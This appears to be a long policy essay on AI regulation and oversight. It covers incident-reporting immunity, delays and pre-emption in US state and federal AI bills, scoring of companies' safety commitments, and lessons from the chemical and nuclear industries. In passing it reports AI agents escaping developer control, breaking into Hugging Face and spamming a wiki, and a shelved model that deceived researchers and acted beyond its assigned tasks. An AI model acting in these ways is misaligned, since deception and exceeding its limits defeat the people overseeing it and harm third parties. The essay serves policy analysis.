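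NASA's staff read each report, remove the names and send warnings to people who can fix the problem. They also publish the lessons and keep a searchable database of the anonymised reports. A pilot who files within ten days can normally escape a fine or suspension for breaking a flight rule, even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a pilot's lack of competence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found that they committed another violation in the previous five years. Even when the immunity applies, the FAA can put the violation on the pilot's record.

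Changing who received the reports made people less afraid to file them, and limited immunity gave them a reason to. As a result, the system collects near misses that would never appear in accident statistics. The reports don't show how common near misses are, because people choose whether to report and NASA does not verify every account.

An AI version would work less smoothly. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident would often identify the company even without its name. Immunity is also worth only as much as the penalty it removes. Suppose a company has a chance d of being caught if it stays silent, faces a fine F, and would lose c in reputation and staff time by reporting. Ignoring other motives, immunity persuades it to report only if

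d × F > c

If the chance of discovery were 10% (an invented figure), the expected penalty from a $1 million fine would be $100,000, probably less than the cost of one bad headline. With a $2 billion fine, it would be $200 million. Limited immunity would therefore matter more in Europe, where fines are larger, than in Illinois. It would also matter more to individual engineers, who have careers to lose, than to their employers.

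A body without the power to punish, perhaps one of the government institutes that already test models, could still collect reports of near misses from all the developers. Aviation kept compulsory accident reports alongside NASA's voluntary reporting system, and AI would need both, along with a duty to warn victims directly. Services Australia, which had a vulnerable server in August, could not have waited for an anonymised bulletin.

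## Look for delay and for weak rules that displace strong ones

A company can escape a rule without defeating it if the rule starts years late or a weaker rule from a higher level of government replaces it. Five devices have this effect, and most are in clauses that few people read.

| Device | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Late start | A start date long after the law passes, or a duty that begins only after some other event |
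| Pre-emption | A ban on state rules about listed subjects, often in the last section |
| One-way threshold | A regulator's power to "increase" a size limit, with no power to reduce it |
| Unfunded office | An official with many deadlines, but no section that sets up the office or authorises money for it |
| Promise of a better rule elsewhere | A letter or speech that supports a national law instead of the state bill about to get a vote |

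### Forty-seven months to the first audit

California's SB 1047 would have made independent audits compulsory from January 2026. Counting the months from the bill's introduction shows how far that date has moved.

| Event | Date | Months since introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of SB 1047 | February 2024 | 0 |
| Newsom's veto | September 2024 | 7 |
| Start of audits under SB 1047 | January 2026 | 23 |
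| Start of audits under the Illinois text of 11 May | January 2027 | 35 |
| Start of audits under the Illinois act | January 2028 | 47 |
| Start of audits under SB 53, as of July 2025 | January 2030 | 71 |

The first compulsory audits will therefore start 24 months later than SB 1047 would have required. Illinois legislators added 12 of those months when they moved the date during negotiations in May 2026. The other 12 come from the veto and the time another state took to pass an audit law. Deleting SB 53's audit clause did not add to the delay, because the audits it required would have started two years after the Illinois ones. SB 1047's date might also have been postponed, as New York City's date for hiring software audits was.

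A firm start date for required audits helps to create the auditors, because audit firms have little reason to recruit specialists until they can count on having customers. This weakens the usual argument for a late start, which is that auditors must exist before a law can require companies to hire them. A date that depends on another event does less to encourage recruitment. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a licensed verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one that has room for a client. If the government never licenses anyone, the duty never starts, though Congress would at least get a yearly report on how many verifiers there were and how much work they could take on.

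### The EU's postponement

European legislators faced a similar choice between a fixed date and a conditional one. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause these duties and those for general-purpose models for two years. Reuters reported that Alphabet and Meta had also pressed for a delay.

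The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they weren't. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The companies' complaint was reasonable, because the European standards bodies were running late and nobody can comply with an unpublished standard. But the companies got only part of what they wanted, since most high-risk duties were postponed by 16 months while the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. The postponement therefore did little to weaken oversight of frontier developers. It mainly hurts people such as job applicants, who will wait longer for protection.

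### From a ten-year moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal safety duties in exchange. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

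Supporters tried again that autumn, this time seeking to add a block on state laws to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders left it out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, saying both sides were "kind of dug in". Thune expected any compromise to leave states some room to regulate.

Later in December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

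On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, the first serious offer of federal duties in return for blocking state rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a three-year freeze on state rules "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed verifiers, and all frontier developers would have had to report incidents. These federal duties would also have lapsed after three years.

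Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no distinction between federalising a law and pre-empting it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

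The best argument for pre-emption is the cost of conflicting rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised the act for offering uniform standards in place of fifty sets of state rules. Some differences between states cost developers little. If deadlines for incident reports differ, for example, a developer can send every report by the earliest one. Separate audits are more expensive. If ten states each required their own annual audit at $5 million (an invented price), a developer would spend $50 million a year, much of it to have different people check the same records. That cost is a good reason for one strong federal audit, but it doesn't justify a freeze that replaces state audits with nothing.

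Early rules may also be wrong, and a temporary law forces legislators to revisit them. The June draft had that advantage, but Congress could have renewed the freeze after three years without renewing the duties.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, overrides state rules on fewer subjects. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed the narrower pre-emption. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had gone no further by September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

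This slow progress matters when a company opposes a state bill by promising to support a federal one. OpenAI did this with SB 1047 in August 2024, and more than two years later there was still no federal law on frontier safety. OpenAI's later endorsement of the FRONTIER Act makes the promise more credible, but the promise didn't protect anyone in the meantime.

### What changed between June and July

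| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | CAISI, the existing federal testing centre, which the draft would have established in law | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money | $100 million a year | None, except fees to run the register of developers |
| State rules it overrides | Rules on developing any AI model | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
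| Length of pre-emption | Three years | No end date |
| Length of the federal duties | Three years | No end date |
| Who must hire a verifier | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the June draft gave CAISI its own section. The July bill creates its responsible office only in a definition, which consists of the official's title and the words "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The bill does not provide for the office's staff, and the official would not need Senate confirmation, as other under secretaries of commerce do.

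The Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of regulations (on safety frameworks, verifiers and changes to models) and two confidential reporting systems. The regulations would have to go through public consultation, which alone often takes agencies more than 180 days. The Under Secretary would then have to judge whether each prospective verifier's methods were adequate, which requires staff who could earn far more at the companies under review.

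IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the $100 million a year in the June draft would have supported CAISI's work on standards and the verifier programme. Congress would still have needed a separate vote to provide the money, because the draft only authorised it. Even so, the figure gave the committees that control spending an estimate of the likely cost. The fees in the July bill can't fill the gap, because they may cover only the cost of the register. New York's amended act is better designed in this respect, since fees on developers pay for its new AI office.

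Another bill could supply some of what is missing. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. But the FRONTIER Act gives that centre no role, so its staff would have no duty to license verifiers. A reader should still check for companion bills like this one before calling an office unfunded.

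It isn't clear who wanted these changes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports some industry objections to the June draft's audits, and the July bill requires fewer companies to hire verifiers. This suggests industry influence, but no published request matches the new revenue and spending thresholds. The loss of funding is even harder to explain as a favour to industry, because a developer that wants quick, competent decisions has reason to want a well-staffed regulator.

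The thresholds for computing, revenue and spending can also only go up. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether to raise them. A sound reason to allow increases is that as computing gets cheaper, more small firms will train models above 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models will no longer be especially dangerous.

But the same technical progress can make smaller training runs dangerous. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate). After t years, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would require

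10²⁶ × 2⁻ᵗ

operations. After three years, that is 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the original amount. A company could then train a model as capable as one the act covers today without becoming a frontier developer under the act. The bill tells the Under Secretary to take such gains in efficiency into account when setting the thresholds, but gives the official no power to lower them. Anthropic's draft, with its threshold of 10²⁵, would still cover the model. A power to move the thresholds both ways would protect small firms equally well and would not leave this gap.

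### Two pre-emption clauses

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set terms for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois acts.

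Anthropic's draft is mostly similar, according to Hashim, and also leaves child-safety laws alone. The main difference is the bar on state suspensions that Calvin criticised. The FRONTIER Act's three areas don't include bans on dangerous releases, so a state could argue that it may still pass a ban like the one New York negotiated away. A federal court might disagree, but under Anthropic's draft the state would have almost no argument.

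The two texts also differ in who can tighten the federal rules once the state rules are gone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary reviews the requirements for safety frameworks every year and can tighten them, while Anthropic's draft leaves any tightening to Congress. This makes the FRONTIER Act clearly the better replacement on this point. Purser told Hashim that if Congress is going to override many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

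### Whether the new rule arrives before the old one goes

Pre-emption is a fair exchange if, before the old rule ends, its replacement is in force, funded and at least as strong. The FRONTIER Act fails the first condition because its bar on state rules has no start date, so it would apply immediately, while several of the federal duties start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the dates would be as follows.

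| Subject | State rule that would fall | Federal duty starts by | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on new models | In force | 1 March 2027 | None |
| General incident reports | In force in three states | 28 August 2027, the deadline for a reporting system | 6 months |
| Published safety framework | In force in California and New York | 1 March 2028 | 12 months |
| Compliance audit | Due in Illinois on 1 January 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 2 months |
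| Licensed verifier | None yet | A year after the first suitable licence | No fixed limit |

For up to a year, American regulators might be unable to fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Most companies would probably leave their frameworks online and keep following them. The federal duty to tell the police about an incident that threatens someone's life would also apply at once. But until regulators could issue fines, the law would offer little protection from a company that behaved badly. The delay would be longer if the new office missed its deadlines, which is likely if it has no budget.

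The federal rules are stronger than the state ones in some respects. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, a requirement that might have covered OpenAI's Medicare breach. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. Verifiers would also check the largest developers, which no state yet requires.

But some mid-sized companies would have fewer duties under the federal bill. Current California law would require a developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $700 million on AI over three years to publish a framework, but the federal bill would not. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules only after opting in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue. If the Under Secretary never issues them, the states could lose their own laws without gaining a clear way to enforce the federal one.

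An amendment could fix most of this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty has started and Congress has funded the office that enforces it. Developers would face differing state laws for perhaps another year, but they would already be complying with most of them. A company that wants uniform rules could accept that delay. If it resisted the amendment, it would seem more likely that it supported the federal bill to get rid of the state laws.

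## Check what the company does once it has agreed

A company that has accepted a rule, or made a voluntary promise in place of one, still has to keep it. Checking whether it does takes patience because the evidence appears months or years later, and the company holds most of it.

### Turn the promise into tests

A promise to develop AI responsibly can't be checked as it stands, because nothing would clearly count as breaking it. A reader has to split the promise into separate acts, then write down who must do each one, by when, and what document or event would settle whether it happened. It is best to do this before looking at the company's record, since anyone who already knows the record will be tempted to pick tests they know the company passes or fails.

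For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released three models between June and mid-September, so a reader should have been able to find 12 tier placements, four for each model. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found none.

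OpenAI may still have assigned the tiers privately, so a careful scorer needs three columns: kept, broken and no evidence. If k promises were kept, b were broken and u are unknown, the true share of kept promises lies between

k / (k + b + u) and (k + u) / (k + b + u)

If a company has kept 16 promises and broken 4, and the outcome of another 10 is unknown (invented figures), it has kept between 53% and 87% of its promises. Reporting both figures avoids treating the company's silence as proof that it broke a promise, or giving it credit for staying silent.

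Even when a commitment is marked "kept", the evidence is usually the company's own account. Public documents can show that a company has a testing team, but they rarely show whether managers overruled it or how the company uses models it never releases.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models to find faults, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

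In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so 76% is respectable, but many scores are still open to dispute. The team published its reason for every score.

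The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 indicators out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% | Companies that make no such models pass automatically; the eight that do average 84% |
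| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies score zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies score zero, but secrecy can be good security |

Companies scored poorly on the promises that involve outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

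The 11 companies that scored zero for protecting weights may still have guarded their models. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything, and a detailed account of its defences might help a thief. Some of the 11 also do little model development of their own. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators for the promise to protect weights, so a company can disclose something about its defences without giving much away.

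The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for minimal effort because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard.

Wang and colleagues also found that the White House had assigned nobody to monitor the companies, and the companies did not have to report what they had done. The researchers did some of that monitoring two years later, but they could not demand documents or impose penalties. They recommend more precise promises, tailored to each kind of company, and suggest that signatories publish an account of their actions after six months. Publishing that account would take almost no effort, so a company that means to keep its promises has little reason to refuse.

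### The Seoul deadline

The companies' next big promise was easier to check because it had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would find intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

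Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and it applied to unspecified future models. xAI then missed its own date for the final version, which it published in August 2025. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025.

The laggards included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. Both still lacked a full framework in summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), although Mistral had also signed the EU Code.

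A fixed date made it easier to embarrass companies into keeping the promise. But meeting the deadline only showed that a document existed, and companies later revised its most demanding part, the promise to stop.

### What the independent ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, publishes the best-known ratings. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where a B is worth 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

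The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check a grade the way they can check Wang and colleagues' 480 judgements. One of the seven experts also runs Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation. But the two exercises used different methods and still put the same three companies on top, which makes the broad ranking more believable than any single grade.

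The survey helps where companies have been silent. Five companies answered it for the first time in the previous edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*) and supplied information missing from the public record. But their answers are still company statements, which need to be checked against what the companies do.

A high rank also doesn't mean that a company is improving. Stanford University researchers score AI companies on transparency, and the average score fell over the year before California's SB 53 took effect (CalMatters, 2025). Only three of the 13 companies they studied regularly reported incidents.

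The July index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect that summer's break-ins by AI agents or how the companies responded.

### When the company rewrites its own plan

Anyone checking a company against its safety framework needs the version in force when the company acted. Companies revise these frameworks often, and SB 53 and its copies mainly hold a company to whatever its framework currently requires.

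OpenAI loosened its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had earlier promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. It no longer promises to do this unilaterally, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. In return, the new version added regular public risk reports, with outside review of some of them.

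Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

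The disadvantage of being careful alone is a serious reason for these changes, and also the best argument for binding rules. But if each company may relax its pledge when a rival does, and each judges for itself whether the rival has, one company's doubtful decision can release all the others. An outside judge of whether the condition had been met would fix this, but neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's revision gives an outsider power over the decision.

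The timing of a revision can be as informative as its wording. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, but a company that changes a rule just before it would apply should expect people to ask whether the model could have met the old one.

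Some revisions have made the plans stricter. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and models that the company uses only internally. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the rewrite to the break-in and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs, a real burden for a company that is always short of computing power.

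*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and explained in *Path to Astra* that a model with that rating needs stronger safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra that month.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing OpenAI's organisation chart, but they can check whether assessments of the same depth continue to appear with each release.

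### SB 53's first year

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own frameworks and barred them from making materially false statements about doing so. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on tips and news reports to find breaches, and for much of the first year it did.

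The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, noticed that the risk tiers were missing when it read OpenAI's publications. In September, as Nolan and Forlini reported, it alleged that the company had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. This is a decent answer for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had published a rating for Astra, though under another name. It does not work for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk.

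Silence also means something different here than under the White House commitments, because developers must publish the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. If OpenAI did assign the tiers privately, it might have broken that publication rule rather than its own plan. A court could still accept the other assessments as an adequate substitute.

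The maximum fine is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes at its reported revenue rate, so a fine would matter mainly because of the publicity.

The Hugging Face break-in was the year's most serious known event, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

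This looks like acceptance, because OpenAI asked for a duty that would have applied to its own recent conduct. But the company's definition would cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would probably have included the Medicare breach, but it would not have included agents filling an open wiki with posts.

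California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted without waiting for an amendment. At the end of September he said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims.

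The caption of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. That gives some support to Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology. The older laws also let the state seek a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter far more than a $1 million fine. But SB 53 may still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes.

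According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but readers who relied on the published cases could easily have underestimated the problem.

A company can resist even a subpoena. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a court agrees, this will cast serious doubt on OpenAI's support for transparency, because the company would have asked for a stronger reporting law while withholding reports from the official who enforces the current one. OpenAI may have had proper legal grounds for some of the redactions.

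We don't yet know how many incident reports companies filed under SB 53 in 2026. The state will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls on California to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report treats the law as a way of gathering evidence for better laws. By that standard, the first year was fairly useful because it exposed the gaps quickly.

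### New York City's missing audits

A law can also fail because companies decide for themselves whether it applies. New York City began enforcing its rules on bias audits of hiring software in July 2023. Employers must commission an audit every year and post a summary online, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that thinks its managers still make the real decisions can decide it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

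Researchers checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits, but we cannot tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool, others may have decided that theirs was exempt, and some may have posted an audit where the researchers could not find it. Compliance could be anywhere from under 5%, if the rules covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if they covered only the 18.

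A regulator with the power to demand records could have narrowed that range. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible agency relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so complaints were unlikely to reveal much. The agency had reviewed 32 employers and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same employers.

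That second check is the most worrying part for AI law. The agency and the auditors examined the same companies under the same rules and got very different results, so the problem was partly that the agency didn't look hard enough. SB 53 is clearer about which companies it covers, because revenue and computing are easier to measure than software's influence on a manager. But it gives companies plenty of discretion over what their frameworks say and whether an event counts as an incident. Officials who rely on complaints about those judgements may not receive any for a long time.

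### The model OpenAI shelved

The best evidence that a company will act on its own standards came in late September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation.

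According to press accounts, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. It was also supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up a stronger product that it had already paid to train, despite competition from other companies. A company that saw its safety tests only as publicity would probably have released the model with a warning.

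OpenAI's sacrifice was limited. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, particularly for businesses that want to leave it unsupervised. OpenAI was also under investigation for the Hugging Face break-in, and releasing a model it knew was deceptive could have been very expensive in court if something had gone wrong.

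These other motives do not make the decision less valuable to the public, and some of them make outside oversight look more effective. If fear of investigators helped keep the model off the market, the investigators influenced the release decision without seeing the test results.

The decision still came from internal oversight. OpenAI designed the tests, set the pass mark, ran the tests and judged the result. No outsider could have forced it to cancel the release, and outsiders might not have known if it had gone ahead. OpenAI's leaders can also override its internal safety advisers, a power the Future of Life Institute advises the company to remove, so the people who shelved this model could approve the next one over the advisers' objections.

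OpenAI knows its models better than any examiner does, and it acted within weeks, while Bonta's lawsuit may take years, so a defender of self-regulation might reply that the result is what counts. That is a good argument for keeping strong internal tests whatever the law requires, but a weaker one for relying on them, because the public learns when a company cancels a release but may never learn that its managers ignored a failed test.

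SB 53 partly connects the two. If OpenAI wrote its alignment standard into its published framework, it would be legally required to apply that standard to every later model. An independent auditor could then compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to find out whether the second model had improved or the company had lowered the pass mark.

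## Compare the record with earlier industries

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, credit raters, auditors, aircraft makers and tobacco companies all faced demands for outside oversight long before AI developers did, and their responses have had decades to succeed or fail. Comparing them can show which conditions accompanied oversight that worked, but it can't predict what will happen in AI. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and these industries cover only a few of them. The cases are also famous because something went badly wrong or unusually well, so they are a poor sample of self-regulation in general.

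History is more reliable for refuting simple claims. If independent auditors examined even one industry and its conduct didn't change, that shows independent auditors are not always enough.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans tended to blame the whole chemical industry for such accidents, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association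 had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies between 1990 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and scored each plant by

RE = E − E*

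where E is the plant's weighted emissions and E* is the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Without that adjustment, a company could look dirty simply because it owned large plants.

The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that it might well have made anyway.

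Later research partly contradicts this. Economists who accounted for companies choosing whether to join estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% between 1988 and 2001. But they also found that it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while routine emissions rarely do.

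The industry responded to the early criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member also had to have an independent auditor certify its management system. Critics of self-regulation often ask for such certification, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

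One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, and the certificate set no limit on emissions. Certification also came late, so there was less left for it to add. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted in an early draft of the emissions paper, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The result is still a warning about the Illinois audit, which will mainly check whether an AI developer follows a plan that the developer wrote.

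### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear utility, including the careful ones. The presidential commission that investigated it told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

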